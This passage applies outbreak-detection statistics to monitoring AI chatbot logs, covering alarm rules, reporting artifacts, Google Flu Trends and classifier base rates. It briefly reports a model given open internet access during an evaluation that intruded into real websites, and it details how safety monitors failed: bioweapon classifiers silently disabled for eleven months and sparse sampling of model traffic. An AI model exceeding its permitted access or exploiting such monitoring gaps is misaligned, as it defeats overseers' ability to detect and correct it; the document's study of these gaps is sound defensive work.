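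*Tradeoffs Driving Policy and Research Decisions in Biosurveillance* (Burkom, Loschen and colleagues, 2008) matches the methods to different kinds of outbreak. Rules that test one day at a time, like C1 and C2, suit sudden spikes, while CUSUM and weighted averages of recent days suit gradual rises. For daily data, baselines of four to eight weeks have worked well, because they are long enough to give stable estimates and short enough to reflect recent conditions. Scan statistics don't require analysts to choose districts in advance, but they produce frequent irrelevant clusters if the program's estimate of how patients are normally distributed is wrong.

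### How many simulated outbreaks the methods detect

Real outbreaks with known start dates are rare, so researchers add artificial ones to a series of counts and check which methods detect them. Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data*, generated 56,000 six-year series and added outbreaks to most of them. C3 detected 82% of the outbreaks, the same share as a CUSUM with a five-year baseline, and had fewer false alarms. This suggested that a health department could detect outbreaks without years of records.

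In the same study, C2 detected 71%, less than C3, but it also gave fewer false alarms. With each method at its standard threshold, C2 signalled on 2.8% of days in the series without outbreaks, and C3 on 4.8%. When Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System*, set the thresholds so that false alarms were equally common, C3 was no more sensitive than C2.

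Zhu and colleagues also tested the effect of serial correlation, the tendency of counts on neighbouring days to resemble each other. They based their simulations on respiratory infections at a Florida hospital, where busy days tended to follow busy days. Such runs set off false alarms, and raising the threshold to prevent them makes real outbreaks harder to detect. With false alarms held at 4%, adding moderate correlation cut one simple chart's chance of detecting an outbreak from about 20% to 7.5%. C2 was much less affected. Chatbot conversations probably follow the same pattern, since a news story or homework assignment keeps many people busy for several days.

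Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, added simulated outbreaks to real counts of four syndromes from nine emergency departments in and around Seattle. They used 310 different outbreaks, each at 183 starting dates, and set every method to produce one alert per 100 days when no outbreak had been added. Regression with weekday, month and holiday terms detected 54% of the outbreaks, and C1, C2 and C3 detected between 34% and 39%.

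Small outbreaks of syndromes with many daily visits were the hardest to detect. Regression detected only 28% of outbreaks for a syndrome with 60 visits a day, compared with 85% for a syndrome with two. When 20 more patients with flu-like illness than the usual 35 arrived in one day, regression detected the increase less than half the time. It detected a one-day doubling 84% of the time, but an alert doctor might well notice that too.

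The evidence on CUSUM is contradictory. Fricker and colleagues simulated both the background counts and the outbreaks, and allowed each method one false alarm per 100 days on average. In one typical test, outbreaks added about 22 cases a day at their peak to an average of 90. CUSUM, applied to the errors of a regression on eight weeks of data, detected nearly 80% of the outbreaks that lasted 15 days, while C1 and C2 detected between 25% and 35%. Part of the advantage came from the longer baseline, but CUSUM also missed far fewer outbreaks than a rule that tested each day separately when both used the same regression.

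Mathes and colleagues tried nearly the same CUSUM on New York's real counts, and it performed worst of six methods. They made 300 test series, each with one artificial outbreak, and allowed false alarms on 5% of days. The best method, Holt-Winters smoothing, keeps a running estimate of the level, trend and seasonal pattern, giving recent days more weight. It detected 19% of the outbreaks, while the city's own scan of citywide counts detected 11%. CUSUM detected only 10% of even the largest one-day spikes, compared with 95% for Holt-Winters.

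The following table shows why a detection rate means little without the conditions of the test.

| | Hutwagner and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues | Mathes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background counts | Simulated | Real (Seattle area) | Real (New York) |
| Alarms without an added outbreak | Different for each method | 1% of days | 5% of days |
| C1 | 60% | 34% | Not tested |
| C2 | 71% | 39% | 13% (modified version) |
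| C3 | 82% | 36% | Not tested |
| Regression | Not tested | 54% | 15% |
| CUSUM | 82% | Not tested | Under 2% |

New York's test was harder because most of its outbreaks were tiny, adding an average of 6 to 20 cases a day to syndromes that averaged 144 to 793. The background also contained real influenza seasons. A CUSUM can stay high for weeks during one, and the test counted each of those days as a false alarm, so the researchers may have needed a very high threshold to keep false alarms down to 5% of days. Fricker and colleagues' artificial background had smooth seasons and independent noise, which suits a regression. The New York result is probably a better guide to how CUSUM would perform on untidy data.

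Local outbreaks were even harder to detect. In a separate test of 120 outbreaks confined to a few postcodes, with an average of two extra cases per postcode a day, New York's spatial scan detected 3%. A scan that also varied the length of the period detected none.

*A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (Colón-González, Lake and colleagues, 2018) measured how long detection takes. The study simulated influenza pandemics in England and outbreaks of cryptosporidiosis, a diarrhoeal illness, from contaminated tap water. It added the simulated cases to real data from emergency departments, family doctors, out-of-hours doctors and a telephone helpline. The baseline was a regression with weekday, holiday and month terms, and an outbreak counted as detected only after alarms on three days in a row.

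All four sources detected every pandemic, but slowly. Family doctors' data were the fastest, taking a median of 47 days for the most contagious strain and 102 days for the least contagious. By then, between 9,000 and 15,000 people had symptoms. An outbreak from tap water had to make about 700 to 1,300 people ill to have an even chance of being detected, and detecting one of that size took around 18 to 21 days. Emergency department data revealed none of the main set of water outbreaks, because few people go to hospital with diarrhoea. No formula can make up for a data source that contains hardly any of the cases, so a harm that users don't mention in conversation may be easier to find in complaints to customer support.

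The English comparison by Noufaily and colleagues suggests that the best method depends mainly on what its users want. England analyses more than 12,000 series a day, and the researchers simulated 16 types to represent them. One regression method detected outbreaks two to three days earlier than another but had false alarms on about 5% of days instead of 2%. The methods ranked much the same for every type of series. The EARS methods C1, C2 and C3 had false alarms on 8% to 19% of days, but the researchers gave them seven-day totals instead of daily counts. Successive totals share six of their seven days, which creates the serial correlation that Zhu and colleagues warn about, so EARS probably has fewer false alarms on daily counts.

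To get one false alarm per 100 days in each of their simulations, Fricker and colleagues had to set EARS thresholds ranging from 2.6 to 18.2, so an AI company should not simply copy a threshold of 3 from public health. It could run a method on its own past counts and adjust the threshold until alarms are rare enough for staff to check each one. It could then add artificial cases to those counts to see what size of rise the method detects.

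### Turning clusters into daily counts

All these methods need a series, meaning counts of the same category at regular intervals. Some facets already provide one. For example, if a multiple-choice facet records whether the assistant discouraged the user from consulting someone else, the daily share of "yes" answers can go straight into a CUSUM or a regression. Clusters cannot provide a series because each run of Clio forms new ones.

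A company could solve this by using a fixed catalogue of clusters. It would run the clustering once, on perhaps four weeks of conversations, and save the centre point and title of every cluster. Each day, a program would summarise and embed a new sample of conversations and assign each one to the nearest saved centre. The wording of the facet and the models that produce the summaries and embeddings would have to stay the same, since changing any of them could move conversations between clusters. The program could also assign stored conversations from the previous eight weeks, so every cluster would have a baseline from the first day.

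K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so the company would need to set a maximum distance from the nearest centre and treat any conversation beyond it as left over. New kinds of use should appear among the leftovers, much as new illnesses appear in MUSES's emerging topics. But there could be many leftovers, as there were when Noble and colleagues applied fixed topics to vets' notes.

Suppose the program samples 100,000 conversations a day and 4,000 are usually left over. If chance were the only source of variation, the daily number of leftovers would have a standard deviation of about 62. A new scam that adds 100 conversations a day would raise that number by 1.6 standard deviations, too little to trigger C1 or C2 on most days. A CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5 would gain about 1.1 a day and pass a threshold of 4 on the fourth day. This alarm would show only that something had changed.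 To find out what, the company would have to cluster the leftovers separately, where the scam would account for one in 41 conversations instead of one in 1,000.

The catalogue would become outdated as people found new uses for the product, so the company would have to re-cluster on a schedule, perhaps every three months. Each new catalogue's series would start with no past data, so the company could assign the last two months of conversations to the new clusters and run both catalogues side by side for a few weeks. Clusters that staff had decided to monitor could stay in every later catalogue, like the topics that New York's staff marked "to monitor".

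A small rise is harder to detect in a large cluster. If 100,000 conversations a day are divided into 1,000 clusters, the average cluster receives 100 a day, with a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone. A sudden increase of 30 would stand out, although it is only 0.03% of the day's conversations. But using smaller clusters means testing more series, which produces more false alarms.

Very small clusters need another precaution, because if a cluster had no conversations for seven days, its standard deviation is zero and a single conversation would produce an infinite score. Tokars, Burkom and colleagues (2009), in *Enhancing Time-Series Detection Algorithms for Automated Biosurveillance*, suggested changes to C2, including a higher minimum standard deviation and an adjustment for the total number of visits. New York adopted both. Adjusting for the total would matter even more to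 an AI company, because growth in users raises the count in almost every cluster. Sampling a fixed number of conversations each day has a similar effect, since each count then reflects a share of all use. But if use doubles and a harm's share stays the same, twice as many people are harmed, so staff would need to watch the estimated total as well.

At the price Anthropic reported in 2024, clustering 100,000 conversations every day would cost about $18,000 a year, and assigning them to an existing catalogue should cost less. Privacy rules are a greater obstacle than cost. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, Clio removes clusters with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50. A cluster that varied between 40 and 60 conversations a day would be missing on its quietest days, so its baseline would be too high. A new harm would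 be missing during its early growth, when the signal would be most useful. Anthropic's safety runs, which skip these minimums, would suit a daily series better.

### What could replace the map

To protect privacy, the version of Clio described in 2024 does not support analysis by geography. But the logs contain other attributes that could show where a rise is concentrated. If a rise occurs only in conversations with the newest model version, the model may have become worse. A rise confined to a single product, such as a browser extension, suggests a fault in that product. A rise concentrated in one language might come from a local scam or from weaker safeguards in that language, and a rise among accounts less than a week old would suggest that someone is creating accounts for abuse.

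Clio can already make part of this comparison. Tamkin and colleagues divided each language's share of a cluster by its share of the whole sample. They found, for example, that Japanese conversations were more likely than average to concern care for elderly people. This method finds lasting differences between groups of users. To find a new harm, the company would have to compare each language's share of a cluster with its share of that cluster in earlier weeks.

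Only some of these attributes have natural neighbours, as postcodes do. A spatial scan combines neighbouring postcodes because outbreaks often spread across a boundary. Account ages and model versions have an order, so a program can scan continuous ranges of them, as MUSES does with patients' ages. Languages and products have no natural neighbours, so the program would have to test each one alone, or test particular combinations.

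Embeddings offer a closer substitute for geography, because the distance between two clusters reflects how similar their subjects are. A program could treat each cluster as a postcode and widen a circle from its centre to include the nearest clusters. This might detect a harm that the catalogue had split among five similar clusters, none of which had grown enough to trigger a signal on its own. It would not help with a harm spread thinly over unrelated subjects, since those clusters would lie far apart. New York's results also show that scans of many small areas can miss nearly everything.

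### Growth rates and alarm rules

The growth-rate colours on Clio's map draw attention to a fast-growing subject that nobody thought to search for. But a growth rate alone doesn't show whether chance could explain the growth. If chance is the only source of variation, a cluster that doubles from 4 conversations to 8 has risen by about two standard deviations, while one that grows by 25%, from 400 to 500, has risen by five. An analyst who looked for the brightest colours would investigate the wrong cluster. A map that also showed a score like C2's would correct this, provided the clusters stayed the same from day to day.

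The main text of the Clio paper gives no threshold, either a count or a growth rate, for treating a cluster as a signal. In the cases it describes, safety staff made that judgment themselves. Anthropic or another company may have an alarm rule for clusters, published elsewhere or used internally.

*FluBreaks* has already applied such rules to data from a company's logs. It ran C1, C2 and C3 on Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated influenza activity from Google searches. Because the figures were weekly, it used baselines of four or eight weeks instead of seven days, and it tried four thresholds for each. But influenza was a known disease, and Google had already chosen what to count. An AI company would have to apply the rules to thousands of clusters, most of them harmless.

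Using Clio around an election or the launch of a new capability resembles the temporary surveillance that CDC designed EARS for. In both cases, staff want to watch closely for a few weeks and have little history to compare with. Fricker and colleagues suggest starting with a CUSUM on a seven-day baseline, which performed about as well as EARS in their simulations, and lengthening the baseline as data accumulate. After a launch, a company could do the same with a catalogue built from the first week's conversations, although use of a new product changes so quickly that the first week may be a poor guide to the second. A harm present from the first day would be part of the baseline, so no rule based on a rise would detect it.

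## Changes in the data that are not changes in the world

An alarm rule can show that a count has risen further than chance would usually explain, but not that more people are ill or that more conversations are going wrong. The count may also have risen because hospitals or companies changed how they produce or record their data. A change in the counts that comes from such a cause is called a reporting artifact, and it can hide a real rise as well as imitate one.

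### Where artifacts arise

Many artifacts come from a change in who is covered. If a large hospital joins a surveillance system, the count for almost every syndrome rises overnight, and if it leaves, the counts fall. A source can also stay in the system but stop reporting a disease. In July 2025, CDC stopped requiring the sites in FoodNet, its network for tracking foodborne illness, to report infections with Cyclospora, an intestinal parasite that spreads mainly on fresh produce. A year later, the parasite caused an outbreak, and by early August CDC had counted more than 22,000 cases in 15 states. According to Techdirt's *Stories from August 05th, 2026* (2026), underreporting and cuts to CDC's funding and staff make that number doubtful.

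A chatbot company's coverage changes whenever it launches a product or enters a new country. If it starts selling to schools, homework conversations multiply even though its existing users behave as before. The number of incidents found also depends on the sampling rate. Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude for misbehaviour by the model. One monitor examines 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which the model uses tools, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If a team moved its work from the first kind of traffic to the second, the monitor would find 1/125 as many incidents, even if the model behaved as before.

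Delay makes the most recent counts too low. A hospital may add a patient's diagnosis days after it reports the visit, so a count based on diagnoses always seems to drop over the most recent days. For AI incidents reported in the news, the delay varies widely. Abraham and colleagues found a mean of 170 days for incidents with self-driving cars, but a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021.

Chat logs have almost no delay of this kind, but they can shrink as users delete old conversations. Suppose users have deleted a tenth of the older conversations by the time a company calculates a baseline from them. If a steady 100 conversations a day concern some subject, the baseline will be 90, and today's count will look like an 11% rise. People probably delete embarrassing or distressing conversations more often than others, so the false rise would be largest for the subjects that safety staff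 most want to watch.

Coding changes alter how people record the same event. When the United States adopted a new international classification for causes of death in 1999, the number of deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell by about 30%. Most of this drop came from new rules for choosing one cause when a death certificate lists several.

Anthropic's child-safety figures may contain an example. Anthropic (2026) counted 5,005 "pieces of content" reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material, in July to December 2025, and 15,079 "reports" in the next six months. If one report can cover several pieces of content, the company changed its unit, and the real rise was larger than the threefold rise in the totals. If only the label changed, the two totals are comparable.

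Publicity can change the data by changing how people behave. In *Should we fear "flu fear" itself?* (2012), McDonnell, Nelson and Schunk studied 18 emergency departments of one US health system during the 2009 swine flu scare. In a week when the public was worried but the virus had not yet arrived in the area, total visits were 7% higher than in a normal week and children's visits were about 20% higher. Chatbot users would probably react similarly. After a news story about someone whose chatbot encouraged a delusion, many people might ask their own chatbot about it, and a cluster of chats on AI and mental health would grow even if no one else had been harmed.

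Publicity affects incident databases even more directly. When Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026, the OECD's incident monitor logged the news coverage as an entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026). A company that discloses more about its own failures can therefore raise the count of AI incidents.

Finally, the method of detection may change. Laboratories used to look for Cyclospora mainly when a doctor asked them to. Many now use a panel that tests a stool sample for a range of germs at once, which reveals cases they would once have missed. These panels were raising the number of known infections during the same years that weaker surveillance was lowering it.

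The equivalent for a chatbot is a new version of the model or classifier that labels the conversations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a classifier that looks for dangerous biology so that it would trigger on "many fewer" harmless requests. The number of biology alarms would drop on the day of the change, even if users kept asking the same questions.

### Google Flu Trends

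Google Flu Trends is the best-known case of a company using its own logs to track illness. Google launched it in November 2008, and Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated each query's share of all searches for each week since 2003. They then tested how well each query's share alone could reproduce CDC's published percentages of doctor visits that involved influenza-like illness in nine regions.

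They then ranked the queries and added them together one by one, starting from the best, until adding more made the predictions worse. This left 45 queries. The final model used their combined share of searches (Q) to estimate the share of doctor visits due to influenza-like illness (I):

ln(I ÷ (1 − I)) = a + b × ln(Q ÷ (1 − Q))

The researchers fitted the constants a and b to past data. On later data they had held back, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures, where 1 is perfect agreement. Google could produce its estimates within a day, while CDC's reports took one to two weeks.

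The first failure came within months, when a new strain of influenza, H1N1, began to spread in the spring of 2009 and Google's estimates for the first wave were far too low. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States during the 2009 Influenza Virus A (H1N1) Pandemic* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by staff at Google and CDC, found that people had searched differently during the pandemic, especially for complications of influenza and for the name of the illness. The outbreak had also started outside the usual season. Google rebuilt the model with a new set of queries in September 2009.

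The second failure was in the opposite direction and lasted much longer. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the worst point, in the winter of 2012–13, the estimates were about twice CDC's figures. A forecast that used only CDC data from a few weeks earlier had an average error of 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google Flu Trends.

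Google blamed publicity for the overestimates. The winter of 2012–13 brought a severe influenza season and heavy news coverage, and healthy people searched for information about influenza. This fits the peak, but it is a poor explanation for two years of almost continuous overestimates.

Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search engine were a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google began to suggest related search terms, and in February 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Both changes could have led people to search more often for information about influenza. The long run of overestimates began two months after the first change, which fits this explanation. But Google had not published the list of queries it used for its estimates, so outsiders could not test the idea.

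A third weakness was present from the start, because the researchers had compared 50 million queries with only 1,152 data points. Some queries were bound to match by chance or because they followed the same seasonal pattern. Searches about high school basketball, for example, rise and fall with the influenza season, and the researchers had to remove them by hand. A model that partly measures winter will do badly when influenza arrives in spring, as it did in 2009.

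Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. The searches did contain information about influenza. When Lazer and colleagues combined Google's estimates with CDC's older data, the average error fell to 0.23 percentage points, lower than for either source alone. But Google needed an independent measure to keep correcting the estimates.

An AI company also changes the product whose logs it measures. If a new model ends every reply with a question, conversations will grow longer and move on to new subjects, so the logs will show a change in what people talk about that the company itself caused. For most harms from chatbots, no one publishes an independent weekly figure that could correct the counts.

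### Artifacts in model-written clusters

Clio adds artifacts of its own because a model decides what each conversation is about. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers, which it published in August 2026, advises them to treat cluster names and descriptions as a model's interpretations of the conversations.

The first problem is a question that requires an answer even when the conversation contains no evidence for one. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a facet that asks a model to infer each user's attitude to running from anything in the conversation. The model might decide that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Similarly, a facet that asks what went wrong in each conversation produces a "problem" every time, so the number of "problems" doubles if use doubles.

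Cluster labels also tend to overstate harm. Clio's instructions tell the model to describe harmful subjects plainly and to slightly prefer clusters that clearly show harm. Claude also tends to name an issue when asked for one, which adds to the effect. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance may be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats may be labeled "overconfidence". The label often reflects the most worrying conversations in a cluster, so a typical conversation is milder than its label.

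This bias is reasonable in a tool for finding leads, because staff can dismiss a false lead but cannot investigate one they never see. But it makes the labels unreliable for counting. If a company compared the number of alarming titles this year with last year's, a small change in the instructions could look like a change in its users or its model.

Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, because the model words its summaries slightly differently each time. Suppose 1,000 conversations about rental deposits form one cluster in the first run. In the second run, the model describes 600 of them as attempts to recover money and 400 as disputes with a landlord, so they form two clusters. Anyone who mistook the two runs for successive months would report a 40% fall in questions about deposits. Anthropic also merges clusters that are too small to release, so a published cluster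 may combine unrelated activities.

For these reasons, Anthropic recommends using a classifier with fixed categories to measure how common something is, then using open-ended clusters to see what each category contains. Health departments do much the same when they count cases of a syndrome and then read the patients' complaints if the count rises.

Clio also assigns each conversation to only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics. If a student asks for help with an essay and later mentions not having eaten for two days, the conversation will probably count as essay writing. So Clio may undercount harms that people mention in passing. If a new model encourages longer conversations, more of them will span several topics and the undercount will grow, which could look like a fall in harm even though the students are no better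 off.

The most serious gap concerns facets about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Anthropic's published accuracy figures, including the 94% in its test on artificial conversations, come from facets about topics. The original research did not validate facets about behaviour or emotion, and Anthropic says nobody should cite those figures in support of them. Yet a facet for detecting emergent harm is likely to be of this kind. For example, "Does the assistant discourage the user from consulting another person?" requires a judgment about behaviour, and its error rate could differ between languages or change with the model that answers it.

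One such error may have reached the final stage of the 2026 pilot with outside researchers. Anthropic's staff read every cluster before releasing the results, and they withdrew an entire University of Oxford facet because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. This check depended on the clusters looking wrong, so it could have missed a prompt that produced plausible but false descriptions.

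To measure such errors, a company could ask people to answer the same facet for a few hundred conversations and compare their answers with the model's. It would need conversations that people are allowed to read, such as those in the public WildChat collection or those whose users had agreed to a review. It would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model.

### Eleven months without a biology alarm

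The artifacts above distort a count. In the following case there was no count to distort.

Anthropic runs classifiers that block conversations in which a model might help someone make a biological weapon. The company disclosed in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that these classifiers had not worked on one large part of its traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the traffic came from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers to help train them. The classifiers checked none of it from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

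The fault was a single setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the logging, so traffic that should have raised an alarm "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The record of alarms for these platforms would have been empty, just as if no contractor had done anything wrong.

Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about.

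To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which contractors try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, which had no such explanation, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

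Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short. The review is fairly good evidence for this, but it has limits. Sonnet 5 with a written instruction is a different tool from the classifiers that should have run, so 1,197 is not the number of alarms they would have raised. The staff who read the 62 transcripts could also correct Sonnet 5's false alarms but not find harmful conversations it had failed to flag.

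The gap also led Anthropic to raise its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low. It had not considered the feedback platforms when it published its previous risk report that month. It now thinks other faults of this kind are more likely to exist.

None of the alarm rules used in syndromic surveillance would have caught this. C1, C2 and C3 detect rises, and the count stayed at zero. A rule that also detected sudden falls would have missed it too. The classifiers had been off on these platforms from the day Anthropic introduced them, so the baseline was always zero and the count could not fall.

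New York's health department has a simpler protection. An analyst checks each morning for missing hospital files, which requires a complete list of hospitals. Anthropic's February report left out the feedback platforms, so an analyst checking against that report would not have looked for their data.

An AI company could list every route by which conversations reach its models and record each day how many conversations from each route every classifier examined. These counts would distinguish a classifier that examined two million conversations and raised no alarms from one that raised none because it examined no conversations, a fault that someone should repair the same day. The company should also control blocking and logging with separate settings, so that staff who need to switch off blocking still keep a record.

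Counting the conversations examined would not reveal a classifier that runs but no longer recognises anything. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the risk report, suggests regularly sending known violations through a filter to confirm that it still catches them. Laboratories do much the same when they test a known positive sample. The company would have to send these test conversations by every route. The classifiers were off only on the contractors' platforms, so a test through the public Claude app would have passed throughout the eleven months.

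A low sampling rate can also leave a monitor with no record of incidents that did occur. If a monitor samples 0.2% of traffic and 500 incidents occur, it will sample one on average and has a 37% chance of sampling none. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic sampled at this rate.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes another case in which problems went undetected for a long time. Anthropic unintentionally gave a model open internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. The company learned of this, and of three intrusions into real websites, only when events at OpenAI prompted a review.

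### Why totals mislead

Even a complete and accurate count can mislead if nobody knows what to divide it by. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans for breaking its rules and the number of users who appeal. The table adds two rates calculated from those figures.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
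| Appeals per 100 bans | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Bans overturned per 100 appeals | 3.3 | 10.6 |

Bans rose almost eightfold in six months. The page gives neither the number of accounts in use nor the number of new ones, so the rise in bans does not show how much misuse changed. Claude may have gained many users. A few spammers may have opened thousands of accounts each, replacing them as fast as Anthropic closed them. Anthropic may also have tightened its detection or its enforcement of a particular rule, such as its ban on use from unsupported regions.

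The rates are more informative than the totals. The share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but appeals were three times as likely to succeed. This suggests that a larger share of Anthropic's bans were mistakes, perhaps because it had made its detection stricter. However, the figures would look the same if staff had become more lenient in judging appeals. To distinguish between these explanations, Anthropic would need to publish the number of new accounts and break down the bans by rule broken and method of detection.

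Mengesha and colleagues show how much a denominator can change the conclusion. They estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. OpenAI had stated that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this share to the estimated number of Americans who use any chatbot each week, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

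They then estimated the share of bad responses from OpenAI's own test results, where it fell from about 60% to 8% by the end of 2025. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the total rose by two thirds while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. Someone who saw only the totals would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous, but might overlook the 1.6 million additional harmful conversations if they saw only the rates.

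These numbers are rough. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the share of bad responses in ordinary ones was probably lower. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues estimate only a 59% probability that the harm was "mitigating", meaning that exposure rose but harm per conversation fell.

For the same harm, a search of the AI Incident Database found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations in those incidents rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters. Most of the jump therefore reflects the publication of these figures rather than a sudden surge in harm.

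Abraham and colleagues try to correct such counts for three artifacts. First, they estimate how long incidents take to reach the database and adjust the counts for recent months upwards. Next, they divide by a measure of exposure, such as the number of miles self-driving cars have travelled. They then use Google Trends, which measures public interest in a search term, to estimate how much of the remaining change comes from media attention. The result should be closer to the real rate of harm, and a statistical model or a panel of experts can use it to assign each month to a phase.

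Raw counts of deepfake incidents stayed near zero until 2023, but the counts corrected for media attention show a lasting rise from March 2022. No independent record exists that could confirm the earlier date. The correction could also remove some of the real harm from the data, because more deepfakes lead more people to search for the word.

The news-based database can be tested on self-driving cars because California's mandatory collision reports provide an independent record. Over 85 months, the database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one of them by up to six months in either direction to allow for delay did not raise the correlation much.

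The researchers then assigned phases to each series by the same rules. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, the excess over chance as a share of the largest possible excess, is therefore close to zero:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

In the news-based series, 54% of the months were in the phase "no evidenced occurrence", although the cars had collisions in those months too.

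This is strong evidence against inferring risk from the number of news stories. It is weaker evidence against the corrections, because the researchers did not fully apply them. The state's mileage figures cover only four of the years, so they based the phases for earlier months on raw counts. They also made no adjustment for media attention, because they judged that its effect on this subject was brief. But better corrections might not have helped much if journalists ignore most collisions, because no adjustment can recover collisions missing from the database.

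Deployment logs avoid this problem, but a company still has to choose a suitable denominator. Suppose 50 of 1,000 daily conversations concern debt, and a new product adds 1,000 daily conversations about programming. Debt's share of conversations falls from 5% to 2.5%, although as many people are asking about it as before. For harmful advice about debt, the best denominator is the number of conversations about debt. Mengesha and colleagues similarly counted only conversations in which users sought support for self-harm.

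### Running the old instrument beside the new

A denominator does not help when the method of measurement has changed, so statisticians apply the old and new methods to the same data. Before the United States switched to a new classification of causes of death in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics recoded most of the deaths from 1996, which had been coded under the old rules. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) reported in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD-9 and ICD-10* that for every 100 deaths the old rules attributed to influenza and pneumonia, the new rules attributed about 70. Epidemiologists therefore knew that the 30% drop in the official number in 1999 came from the new rules rather than a medical advance.

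An AI company can do the same with two versions of a classifier. Suppose the old version flags 5,000 of last month's conversations and the new one flags 2,000 of the same conversations, a ratio of 0.4. If the new version flags 2,600 conversations this month, the company can compare that with the 2,000 and see that flags have risen by 30%. Compared with the old version's 5,000, they would seem to have fallen by almost half.

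The ratio is valid only while the mix of conversations stays similar. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to ignore more harmless requests, so the ratio would be low in a month with a lot of biology homework and higher during the summer holidays. Anthropic should calculate the ratio separately for each product and language, and run both versions of the classifier side by side for several weeks.

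Clusters need an additional step, because even an unchanged program gives different results each time it runs. Before comparing an old summarising model with a new one, the company could run the old one twice on the same conversations. Only differences larger than those between these two runs would be evidence that the new model describes conversations differently.

To find out whether a new version of the chatbot has changed what people say to it, the company could leave a small, randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a few weeks. Running two classifiers on the same conversations cannot show this. If conversations about loneliness increase in both groups, the cause is probably something outside the product, such as the news or the season. If they increase only among users of the new version, the update caused the increase, though staff would still have to find out whether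 it makes people lonelier or just more willing to talk about loneliness. Google could have tested Lazer and colleagues' explanation this way, by withholding the new search suggestions from some users and comparing how often each group searched for influenza.

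## Rare harms and false alarms

A search for something rare produces mostly false alarms, even if the data and the classifier never change. This happens because the base rate, the share of examined items that are real cases, is low. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

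### How the base rate determines the share of real flags

A classifier's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. Staff who receive the flags care about a third number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are real. For a base rate p:

true flags = p × sensitivity

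false flags = (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

PPV = true flags ÷ (true flags + false flags)

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful in some particular way, so the base rate is one in 100,000. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful conversations. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, which is about 10,000. The PPV is 90 ÷ 10,090, or about 0.9%. If each flagged conversation took two minutes to read, the company would need about 42 people working eight hours a day, and about 99 of every 100 conversations they read would be harmless.

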